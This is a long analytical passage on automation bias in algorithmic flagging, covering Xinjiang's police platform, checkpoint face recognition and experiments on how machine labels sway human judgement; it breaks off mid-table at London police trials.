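In Xinjiang, a region in north-west China, police used a central computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. It gathered data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits, and sent police the names of people to investigate. Most of the people targeted in the region were Uyghurs and other Muslims. Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officers used with the platform and, with the security company Cure53, examined its code to work out what the app did. Human Rights Watch published the results in 2019 as *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

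The app directed officers' attention to 36 types of people. Some had done nothing illegal, such as people who rarely spoke to their neighbours or avoided using the front door. The platform could also flag someone for using an unusual amount of electricity. An officer then had to investigate and report back through the app.

This creates a problem distinct from false matches and record errors, because the rule for flagging people can itself be wrong. Suppose the platform correctly identifies a woman and flags her because an accurate meter reading shows that her household used a lot of electricity last month. An officer could complete every technical check and find no mistake, because the fault is in treating that reading as grounds for suspicion.

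A former detainee gave Human Rights Watch one of the few accounts that mention a colour. About a week after leaving detention, the person set off an orange alarm on entering a shopping mall, and police took them to a station. When the person protested that the authorities had already found no guilt, the police advised them to stay away from public places. The officers seem not to have doubted the person's account, but they didn't remove the flag, or perhaps couldn't. The flag kept the person from moving around freely even though the officers who responded had no reason to make an arrest.

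According to a classified Chinese bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the bulletin in November 2019 as part of the China Cables, a set of classified Chinese documents.

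About 67% of the flagged people were detained, 64% in the camps and 3% in criminal custody. The platform flagged people for investigation, so an official who investigated someone and left them at home was not acting against it, and the other 33% can't be treated as an override rate. Some of that 33% may also have been under surveillance or beyond the officials' reach. The bulletin shows that a flag very often ended in detention, and that with nearly 3,500 new names a day, officials can't have spent long on many of them.

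Officials had little freedom to clear people. In another of the leaked bulletins, the regional authorities told them to investigate flagged people one by one and to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated" training. Officials therefore had orders to detain anyone they were unsure about. Proving that somebody is not a threat is very hard, so this rule would turn most weak flags into detentions even if no official trusted the computer.

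Officials also had to think of their own positions, because the app scored them on how well they completed their tasks and let supervisors watch their work. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, interviewed local officials who described quotas for sending residents to the camps. An official with a quota to meet could use the platform's list simply as a source of names. The flag would then affect who was sent to a camp more than how many people were sent.

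China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated and said the centres provided vocational training to prevent terrorism. Experts who examined the papers for the journalists judged them authentic. In December 2019 Shohrat Zakir, then head of the regional government, said all the trainees had "graduated". A year later Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, whom the platform had flagged, most of them for lawful behaviour. The list includes only detainees, so it can't show how many flagged people officials had cleared.

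The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang. Two years later it said many of the laws and policies behind them remained in place. These findings don't show how police use the platform today, and the weekly figures are from the height of the detention campaign in 2017.

### Orders, quotas and the power to say no

| | What the flag meant | Who could set it aside | Order or quota behind it |
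|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza | Suspected militant | Unknown at the checkpoint; soldiers released Abu Toha after two days | Routine photographing of people passing through; no known detention quota |
| Iraq and Afghanistan | One of six tiers, from "detain" to "track movement" | For tier 2, the commander on the scene could choose questioning; for tier 1, no stated discretion | Written guidance and a reported enrolment goal; no known detention quota |
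| Xinjiang | Behaviour, contacts or history to investigate | Investigating officials, if they could rule out suspicion | Orders from the regional government, scores for officials and reported quotas |

The same flag can lead to very different results depending on what an official has to do when in doubt. An American commander unsure about a tier 2 match could question the person and take no further action. An official in Xinjiang with the same doubt had orders to send the person to a camp. The difference in outcome would be evidence of their different orders, but would show little about how much they trusted the machines.

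The effect of a quota also depends on what it counts. The Pentagon's reported goal in Afghanistan was to enrol a certain number of people, and Israeli soldiers described quotas for photographs in the West Bank. A soldier can meet such targets without detaining anyone. In Xinjiang, where officials had quotas for detentions, they had a reason to accept a doubtful flag and no reason to check it for mistakes, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the label there.

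The American tier 2 procedure would be much more useful for that purpose if the army kept records of it. Each alert should have produced a request for the reason, an answer from the intelligence staff and a decision by the commander. A researcher with those records could count how often commanders chose questioning over detention, and whether they chose it more often when the reason was weak. Commanders who detained people as often when the reason was weak as when it was strong would have been responding mainly to the tier.

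## Experiments on matching faces when a machine has already answered

A soldier who doubts a red result can compare the person at the gate with the stored photograph, if the screen shows one. In the invented example where 32% of red results at a gate are right, a comparison made independently of the colour raised that figure to 68%, while one swayed by the colour raised it only to 43%. Psychologists have measured how well people compare strangers' faces and how much a machine's answer sways them. They tested students, passport staff and members of the public, not soldiers at a checkpoint.

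### How well people match strangers' faces

People easily recognise faces they know, but they are much worse at deciding whether two pictures show the same stranger. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put the usual error rate at 10–20% with good photographs and above 30% with the more varied pictures found in real work.

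Matching faces every day at work doesn't seem to make people much better at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them, which is close to what a soldier does. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a second test they did no better than students.

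Choosing from a list of lookalikes is harder still. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), a program searched more than a million Australian passport pictures and returned the eight faces most like the applicant's. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that none of the faces matched. Untrained people were correct on 47.6% of the lists, and passport staff who used such software at work on 48.1%. Seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%, mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. Years in the job made no difference. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* reviews an experiment with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, in which people did worse on longer lists.

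When a checkpoint shows a single colour, the system has already picked one face, and the soldier only has to decide whether it matches the person being checked. This is hard when the red is false, because the two people look alike enough that a good algorithm couldn't tell them apart. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on such pairs, taken from the mistakes of four commercial algorithms. The reviewers did not see the algorithms' answers. They wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches that occur only at loose thresholds, where between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers match. At the strictest thresholds tested, where between one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs match, they accepted 21%.

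A strict threshold removes the obvious false matches and leaves those between people who really look alike. An army still gains overall, because making the threshold 100 times as strict leaves about a hundredth as many false matches. Even if soldiers accept two and a half times as large a share of them, the number that get past both checks falls about 40-fold. But soldiers at a checkpoint with a strict threshold have less reason to trust their own comparisons, and searches of large databases need strict thresholds to keep false alarms down. At the strictest settings, reviewers also accepted nearly twice as many of one algorithm's mistakes as of another's, although the algorithms were about equally accurate.

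The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. Edakoth and colleagues had chosen the true matches that the algorithms scored as least alike, and three quarters of all the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged the answer "different". At a checkpoint, rejecting a true match would mean letting a wanted person go.

### What a coloured label does to the answer

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, used the labels most like the colours on a soldier's screen. Ninety students, 30 in each of three experiments, looked at pairs of faces labelled "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for 20%.

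The colours follow the logic of a passport gate, where "same" means the traveller owns the passport and may pass. In a search for wanted people, "same" means the traveller is on the list, and the screen turns red. In this experiment, the equivalent of a false red is therefore a green "same" label on a pair of different people.

In the first experiment, Fysh and Bindemann told the students to ignore the labels. The students were still less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones, scoring 72% against 81% on pairs showing the same person and 61% against 69% on pairs showing different people. In the second experiment, they told the students that some labels were wrong and to check each pair carefully. An army would tell its soldiers roughly the same thing, but this instruction made the labels more influential. Accuracy on pairs showing different people was 70% with a correct label and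 48% with a wrong one.

In the third experiment, the labels were always correct for the first two thirds of the session, and during the first third the students were also told after each answer whether they were right. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 points lower with a wrong label than with a right one. That figure is unreliable because each student saw only one such pair, for 30 judgements in all. A drop is plausible, though, since the students had just learned that the labels were reliable.

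Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used a cleaner design with more people. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 pairs of faces on paper and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no labels, while the others saw each pair labelled either "same person" in green or "different people" in orange. Each pair had one label for half of this second group and the opposite label for the other half, so any difference in the answers came from the label rather than the faces. Among pairs that showed two different people, volunteers accepted as a match 25% of those labelled "same person", 17% of those labelled "different people" and 19% of those with no label.

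Half of the volunteers who were given answers believed that a computer had supplied them, and the other half believed that a person had. Although more of them distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than a computer's (8%), both sources swayed them equally. Before Blue Wolf, soldiers got their answers by radio from an operations room. If soldiers reacted like these volunteers, an answer given by radio would have biased their face comparisons about as much as a colour does.

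The results can replace the invented figures for the soldier's check. The last column shows how often a red that the soldier accepts would be right at the example gate, first when people judged without a machine's verdict and then when the label was "same". For Fysh and Bindemann, pairs with a yellow label stand in for pairs without a verdict.

| Experiment | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Chance that an accepted red is right |
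|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 76%, then 81% | 37%, then 39% | 49%, then 50% |
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check labels | 74%, then 85% | 31%, then 52% | 53%, then 44% |
| Howard and colleagues | 70%, then 72% | 19%, then 25% | 64%, then 58% |

The invented soldier accepted 20% of false matches when judging independently and 60% when swayed, a larger jump than in any experiment in the table. Over 100 days with 200 false reds, the label would lead to about 42 more wrongful detentions by the second row's figures and 12 more by the third's. Even without a label, the participants were worse at the task than the invented soldier, so much of the danger comes from how hard it is to compare strangers' faces.

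### Threshold or ability

A label could cause these errors by drawing people's attention away from the faces, making them worse at telling the faces apart. Or people could see the faces just as well but need less resemblance before they answer "same".

Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each pair gives the viewer an impression of similarity, and that the viewer answers "same" when the impression passes a personal cut-off. The ability to tell pairs apart, written d′, is

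d′ = z(share of true matches accepted) − z(share of false matches accepted)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Somebody who guesses scores 0. Somebody who merely becomes readier to say "same" accepts more of both kinds, and d′ stays where it was.

Howard and colleagues found a d′ of 1.39 without labels, 1.38 with the label "different" and 1.24 with "same". The margins of error overlap, so they found no clear loss of ability. The cut-off did move in the direction of the label. They describe the shift as a full step on their seven-point scale, for instance from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person". That holds for answers near the middle of the scale, but the average answer moved by only 0.39 of a point.

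Fysh and Bindemann had suspected that inattention was the cause, but a rough calculation from their second experiment supports Howard's explanation instead. With a "same" label, d′ falls only from about 1.1 to 1.0, while the cut-off drops a lot. If Howard is right, telling soldiers to look harder will do little good, because they are already looking. Telling them how often a red result is correct at their gate would be more useful. But Howard's volunteers worked from a sheet of paper with no time limit, whereas a soldier watching a crowd may not look at the photograph at all.

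Moving the cut-off is reasonable when the machine is usually right. Howard's labels were right only half the time and so carried no information, but the volunteers couldn't have known that.

### People and machine against the machine alone

Carragher and Hancock asked whether people improve on a machine's answers, which is the usual reason for keeping a person in charge. In five online experiments, 608 people in Britain judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 for which some of them saw a computer's answers. The researchers based these answers on a real algorithm that had made no mistakes on these faces, and added errors.

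| Machine's accuracy | People alone | Same people with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6%, verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6%, verdict and similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9%, people knew the figure | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9%, people did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5%, wrong on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, wrong on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8%, people knew the figure | 73.9% | 73.6% |
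| 54.8%, people did not know it | 76.0% | 75.0% |

A good machine made people more accurate, but in every case they did worse than the machine alone. In the first experiment, people knew from the start that the machine was right 97.6% of the time. It was wrong on two of the 84 pairs, while the people using it made about 14 errors each, so they must have rejected at least 12 of its correct answers.

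Participants were also poor at catching the machine's mistakes. When the machine was wrong about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own, accuracy on those pairs fell. So people accepted some wrong answers they could have corrected, and rejected many right ones. Automation bias explains only the first of these errors. People often override the machine in the laboratory, where doing so has no consequences for them.

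The bad machine, which was right on 54.8% of pairs, did no measurable harm. Carragher and Hancock suggest that people noticed its mistakes and gave it less weight, but the result would look much the same if people had followed both machines equally. Labels that are right about half the time mislead people almost as often as they help, so the effects nearly cancel out. If right and wrong labels are equally persuasive, the 7.4-point gain from the machine that was right on 92.9% of pairs implies a gain of less than one point from the bad one. The measured change was a fall of 0.4 points, which is too close to that figure to tell the two explanations apart.

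In *Understanding the influence of design‑related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found that a few people outperformed an algorithm that was about 93% accurate, though the group as a whole did not. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which people who trusted automation more benefited more from its help. An army could test its soldiers and assign the best performers to the screens.

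A soldier's check can still be useful when the machine is often wrong. In Carragher and Hancock's tests, half the pairs showed the same person and the machine was nearly always right. At the example gate, two reds in three are wrong, so a person has far more errors to correct. Suppose soldiers there performed like Edakoth's reviewers at the strictest settings, accepting 67% of true matches and 21% of false ones. Over 100 days they would detain about 64 of the 95 wanted people who showed red and 42 of the 200 innocent ones. Detaining everyone with a red would catch all 95 and wrongly hold all 200. Soldiers who checked would make the right decision on 75% of reds, compared with 32% for the machine alone, but they would release 31 wanted people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad it is to release a wanted person compared with detaining an innocent one.

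### Judging first, or seeing a score

One way to protect a person's judgement is to collect it before showing them the machine's answer. A computer can then combine the two. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a test in which the combined decisions of one examiner and the best algorithm were right every time, although neither was perfect alone. Combining them works because the person and the machine make different mistakes, but seeing the machine's label before deciding makes the person's mistakes more like the machine's.

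Judging first is less clearly helpful when the person also makes the final decision. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Americans pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants answered, saw the verdict of a machine that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the machine's.

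Each person answered twice, so the experiment shows directly how often a wrong machine answer overturned a correct human one. The machine was wrong in 774 judgements, and in 138 of these people gave up a correct first answer to agree with it. In another 1,513 cases they dropped a wrong answer for the machine's right one. The machine corrected about 11 mistakes for each one it caused. That ratio depends on the machine's accuracy and would be much worse if most of its reds were false.

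People who had initially guessed switched to the machine's wrong answer 33% of the time, and those who had been "definitely" sure did so only 6.7% of the time. Committing to an answer first evidently gives confident people some protection against the machine's errors. But Hua and colleagues had no group that saw the machine's answer first, so the experiment can't show whether judging first reduces the number of wrong answers people accept. The faces had also disappeared by the time the machine's answer appeared, whereas a soldier could look again.

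At a checkpoint, the software would have to hide the colour until the soldier had answered. Red Wolf's cameras photograph people as they approach, so the soldier may know the colour before getting a proper look at the face.

Showing the similarity score, which seems an easier remedy, has had disappointing results. In Carragher and Hancock's second experiment, people saw a score from 0 to 1 and knew that 0.5 was the threshold. The machine's two mistakes in each half had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold than any correct answer, so someone who doubted only the closest calls could have caught both. People who saw the score did not do significantly better than those in the first experiment who saw only the verdict. However, catching both mistakes would have added only 2.4 points, a gain that such an experiment could easily fail to detect.

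Kokje and colleagues found that seeing the machine's score made people slightly more accurate and more certain, but did not help them reject wrong advice. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that people were equally accurate whether they saw a score or only a verdict. But those who saw only the verdict leaned towards answering "match" and were over-confident about difficult pairs. A colour is also a verdict without a score, so adding a score might make a soldier less sure of a doubtful red. There is little evidence that it would reduce wrongful detentions.

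### Differences at a real gate

A wrong answer in these experiments had no consequences. Carragher and Hancock paid their participants £2.50, and many of the students took part for course credit. None of them had an order from an officer, feared that the face on the screen belonged to someone with a knife, or expected to have to explain a release. Fear and orders would probably make soldiers accept more reds than these volunteers did, so the frequent overriding in Carragher and Hancock's results is a poor guide to how often soldiers override.

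The labels also differed in kind, because "same" is a statement about two pictures that a person can check by looking at them, whereas "arrest" is an instruction. Comparing faces can't reveal an error in the person's record, so these experiments apply only to false matches, and only when the soldier sees a photograph.

Hua and colleagues added time pressure, and participants changed their answers to agree with the machine more often after a two-second look than after a ten-second one. They did not accept significantly more of the machine's mistakes after the shorter look, but it made only two in each condition. Participants also had unlimited time to answer and no queue in front of them.

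Unlike the volunteers, soldiers can check a person's identity card. At checkpoints such as those in Hebron, where the same residents cross every day, soldiers may also know the person and catch a false match that a stranger would miss.

The rarity of reds may matter more than any of this. The checkpoint soldier who spoke to Breaking the Silence never saw one. A first red after months of greens would resemble Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment, in which people saw a wrong label after a long run of correct ones. The label had its largest effect in that experiment. White and colleagues suggest measuring real performance by adding known matches to the lists that passport staff review. An army could similarly plant false reds in a training exercise, using actors so that no traveller is detained for the test.

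## Experiments on threat warnings and risk scores

Researchers have also tested how people respond to instructions or warnings from a machine. These resemble a red signal at a checkpoint more closely than a verdict on two photographs does. The experiments used flight simulators, imaginary drone strikes and predictions about teachers. In some, people followed unreliable advice about two thirds of the time, and in others about a tenth of the time.

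### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

In the classic experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right.

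Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none of them.

The aid still improved the total score. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.7. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published article, says in its summary that students without the aid did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the article's sample as 80 students, so the article and the NASA report probably describe the same experiment. The summary's claim matches the results for the events on which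 the aid failed, but not the total score.

The scores show what the students gained and lost. On the 88 events where the aid was right, it added about 11 correct responses, or 0.127 per event. Its 12 failures cost about six correct responses, or 0.52 per failure. If students reacted the same way at any error rate, the aid would stop being useful when

0.127 × (1 − share of failures) = 0.52 × share of failures

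which happens when the aid fails on about 20% of events. The figure doesn't carry over directly to a checkpoint. The students could do most of the task without help, whereas a soldier could hardly pick a wanted stranger out of a queue, so a correct red adds much more. But the students' aid gave a right instruction about 94% of the time, and at the example gate only 32% of reds are right.

On average, the students thought the aid was about 82% reliable, well below the true figure. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). They answered the question about responsibility after the flights, though, so some may have been making excuses for their errors.

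Skitka then tested whether people look at contrary evidence and dismiss it, or never look at it. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying an airliner after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students knew how reliable each source was, and the reliability of the sources changed from one question to the next. Over 18 choices, they usually chose the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. A similar scenario about a car gave the same result.

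The students in the simulator therefore probably followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges. In the face-matching experiments, by contrast, people seemed to look at the faces and still lean towards the label. A checkpoint screen that showed the age of an arrest order as prominently as the colour might help a soldier who would otherwise not check it. But the evidence for this comes from hypothetical choices made without time pressure.

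### Enemy or civilian

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a task with higher imagined stakes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight pictures, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, for about two thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

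The 135 people in the laboratory changed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. They almost never changed their answer when it agreed. In the laboratory, 72% of first answers were right, but only 54% of final answers were right after the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online version, people changed their answers 67.9% of the time when a talking, gesturing humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1% of the time when a plain machine showed its disagreement in a text box. The effect therefore also occurred with a text display, which is closer to a coloured label than a humanoid robot is.

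Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and in hindsight it was, because the robot's answers were random. But the participants couldn't have known that, since they had only a faint memory to go on and received no feedback on who was right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. People who believe a robot is better at a task than they are should accept its answer when they are unsure. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent, and a soldier who never learns whether a red result was correct could make the same assumption for years.

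In the laboratory, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident in it (66% sure on average) than those who changed (49%). The odds of a change were also about 1.6 times as high when the first answer was "enemy" as when it was "civilian". To follow a false red, a soldier who sees an ordinary traveller has to make the change that people resisted more, from "civilian" to "enemy". The resistance may be weaker at a checkpoint, because detaining someone by mistake seems less terrible than killing them.

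### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing.

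People with a moderate background in the subject, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. They changed their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

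These figures include every change of answer, even from wrong to right. A person who changed only 16% of the time may have been good at spotting bad advice or may have ignored good advice too. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show that a person's reliance on AI would follow the curve as they learned more about it. If it did, a short briefing could make soldiers who knew nothing about AI more reliant on it.

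People who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who had identified every aircraft correctly in a practice round changed them about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every one wrong. Training soldiers to check documents and faces may therefore do more to make them question a label than teaching them how AI works.

### West Point cadets

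In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

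The AI's advice was wrong in only about half of those trials. After adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets gave in to 8.3% of the wrong advice and the public to 18.2%. These figures still understate how often wrong advice changed a right answer, because some people had already answered wrongly. The cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%. If both groups did as well in the test as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's.

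The cadets' training may explain the difference, since West Point teaches all of them about military technology and decision-making. But the academy also selects its students, and the experiment can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the test three years before the cadets did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were much more likely to ignore good advice than to accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably far too high, because only about half of the trials included correct advice, and the cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of it. The count seems to include trials in which the advice confirmed an answer that was already right, so there was nothing to reject.

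Kahn and colleagues tested cadets, who identified aircraft on a screen and earned a small course bonus for taking part. They describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They call for tests of non-commissioned officers and of officers later in their careers, who might do better or worse than cadets. No experiment has been found in which serving soldiers decide whether to detain someone.

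Accidents provide some evidence about serving soldiers, but it is hard to interpret. During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* treats this as a case of automation bias with tragic consequences. Horowitz and Kahn, who count three deaths, write that the automated identification system failed and that it was established practice to leave the system on its automatic settings. A crew that followed this practice may have been obeying its organisation rather than trusting the machine too much.

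### Advice that contradicts other evidence

The strongest evidence against automation bias comes from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, showed participants a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly, along with evidence that contradicted it. Like a risk score, the prediction estimated how someone would behave in future. Some participants were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. In three experiments, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

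This shows that people did not prefer a machine's advice to a person's. It is a weaker test of automation bias as defined here, because someone who gave too much weight to both kinds of advice would also show no preference. But few people followed the advice at all. In the second experiment only about one in ten did, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to obey machines.

The amount of evidence people had to check the advice against may explain much of the difference between the experiments.

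| Task | What people could check | Unreliable advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Accurate gauges, while busy with other tasks | 65% of wrong instructions |
| Drone strike, laboratory | Only their memory of a brief image | 58% of random disagreements |
| Drone strike, online | Only their memory of a brief image | 67% of random disagreements |
| Aircraft, young public | A picture and a guide, under time pressure | about 18% of wrong advice |
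| Aircraft, cadets | A picture and a guide, under time pressure | about 8% of wrong advice |
| Teachers, second experiment | Other evidence about the teacher | about 10% of contradicted advice |

People followed unreliable advice most often when they had nothing to check it against or were too busy to check. The tasks differ in many other ways, so the table can't prove that this was the cause. If it was, a soldier who can check a false match against an identity card should do about as well as the cadets, while a soldier facing a record error should do about as badly as the people in the drone experiment.

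### When everyone scanned belongs to one group

In the second Dutch experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs about a group. 12.3% of people followed a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, compared with 8.6% when it concerned another teacher.

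The gap is small, and most of it came from people who thought the advice came from a human expert. Among those who received the algorithm's prediction, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. In the third experiment, with civil servants, the difference was reversed. The three experiments therefore give only weak support for selective adherence to algorithms.

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Officers who behave like this can catch a machine's mistakes, but they will also reject correct advice that contradicts their prejudices.

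Selective adherence would be very hard to detect at a West Bank checkpoint where soldiers scan only Palestinians. The Dutch experiment could detect it because only some of the teachers belonged to the minority. If soldiers regard Palestinians in general as dangerous, they may accept almost every red result, and there is no second group to compare. An observer would see a high rate of compliance and could easily mistake prejudice for trust in the machine.

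Soldiers' responses to green results would help distinguish too much trust in the machine from a view of Palestinians as a threat. A soldier who trusts the machine too much would probably follow both red and green results, letting people marked green pass without further checks, while one who sees Palestinians as a threat would probably follow the reds but doubt the greens. The checkpoint soldier's security checks after a green result fit the second explanation, unless they were routine.

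Researchers could also test whether soldiers respond differently to a red signal for different Palestinians. The first sergeant who photographed people in Hebron picked young men and left out an old woman. If soldiers have a similar picture of what a threat looks like, they may question a red signal for an old woman but accept one for a young man. In a laboratory, researchers could ask soldiers to judge the same record and red signal under a Palestinian name and a Jewish Israeli name.

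The two explanations call for different remedies. Telling soldiers that two out of three reds are wrong should reduce excessive trust in the machine. It may have little effect on a soldier who would have suspected the traveller anyway and sees the red as confirmation. A more accurate system would give such a soldier fewer false reds to act on, but it would not make the soldier believe the greens.

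### What reduced undue reliance

Teaching people about their own tendency to make these errors had the clearest effect. In a second flight experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them.

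The first group followed an average of 3.84 out of six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. The full training cut these errors by about a third compared with the first group, but students who received it still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It did not reduce the number of events they missed when the aid gave no alert. At a checkpoint, similar training might make soldiers more careful about red results without making them more alert to wanted people whose results are green.

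Two simpler measures, displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction on the screen and adding a second crew member, had no measurable effect. The second crew member helped to watch the instruments but also had arithmetic problems to solve. Similarly, two soldiers at a checkpoint screen may not be safer than one if the second is also watching the queue.

The students flew immediately after their training, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for a week, let alone a tour of duty. A soldier who has seen hundreds of correct green results since the training may have forgotten the warning by the time a false red one appears.

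Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites an experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000 as evidence that accountability can improve performance. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in airline-style cockpits and found that making them accountable had no significant effect.

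Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they looked back at the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. The more experienced pilots in the study were more prone to omission errors, according to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*.

According to a review by Lerner (2003), accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse. At a checkpoint, its effect would depend largely on which decisions soldiers had to justify. If they had to explain every release after a red warning but no detentions, they would have another reason to detain. A fairer test would compare soldiers who had to justify both kinds of decision with soldiers who had to justify neither.

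Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, in their explanations, were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. A soldier who explains an arrest hours later might similarly recall, sincerely but wrongly, that the traveller looked nervous. A written reason would be more useful if the soldier recorded it before knowing the result of the arrest, and if the system kept a copy of what the screen had shown.

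Another possible safeguard is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments did this, but those in the drone experiment still changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so a first judgement may still have helped. At a checkpoint, this safeguard could help only with false matches, because a soldier can judge a face before seeing the colour but cannot judge the record.

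## Police officers and face matches: observed operations, arrests and risk levels

Police officers responding to a face match can lose a wanted person in a crowd or frighten an innocent one in the street, which volunteers in a laboratory can't do. Researchers have watched how officers respond to these matches. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, followed six trials of live face recognition, in which cameras scan everyone who walks past and compare each face with a watchlist. The software has improved greatly since then, so the error rates are out of date. But the report traces each alert from the screen to the street, which no published study of a military checkpoint appears to do.

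### Forty-two alerts in London

The software alerted officers in a control van whenever a face scored at least 0.55 against a watchlist picture. The officers compared the two pictures and decided whether the match was more likely right than wrong. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to colleagues on the street, who stopped the person and asked for proof of identity.

Leaving out three alerts that came before the street teams were ready and one repeat, the cameras produced 42 alerts.

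| Trial | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
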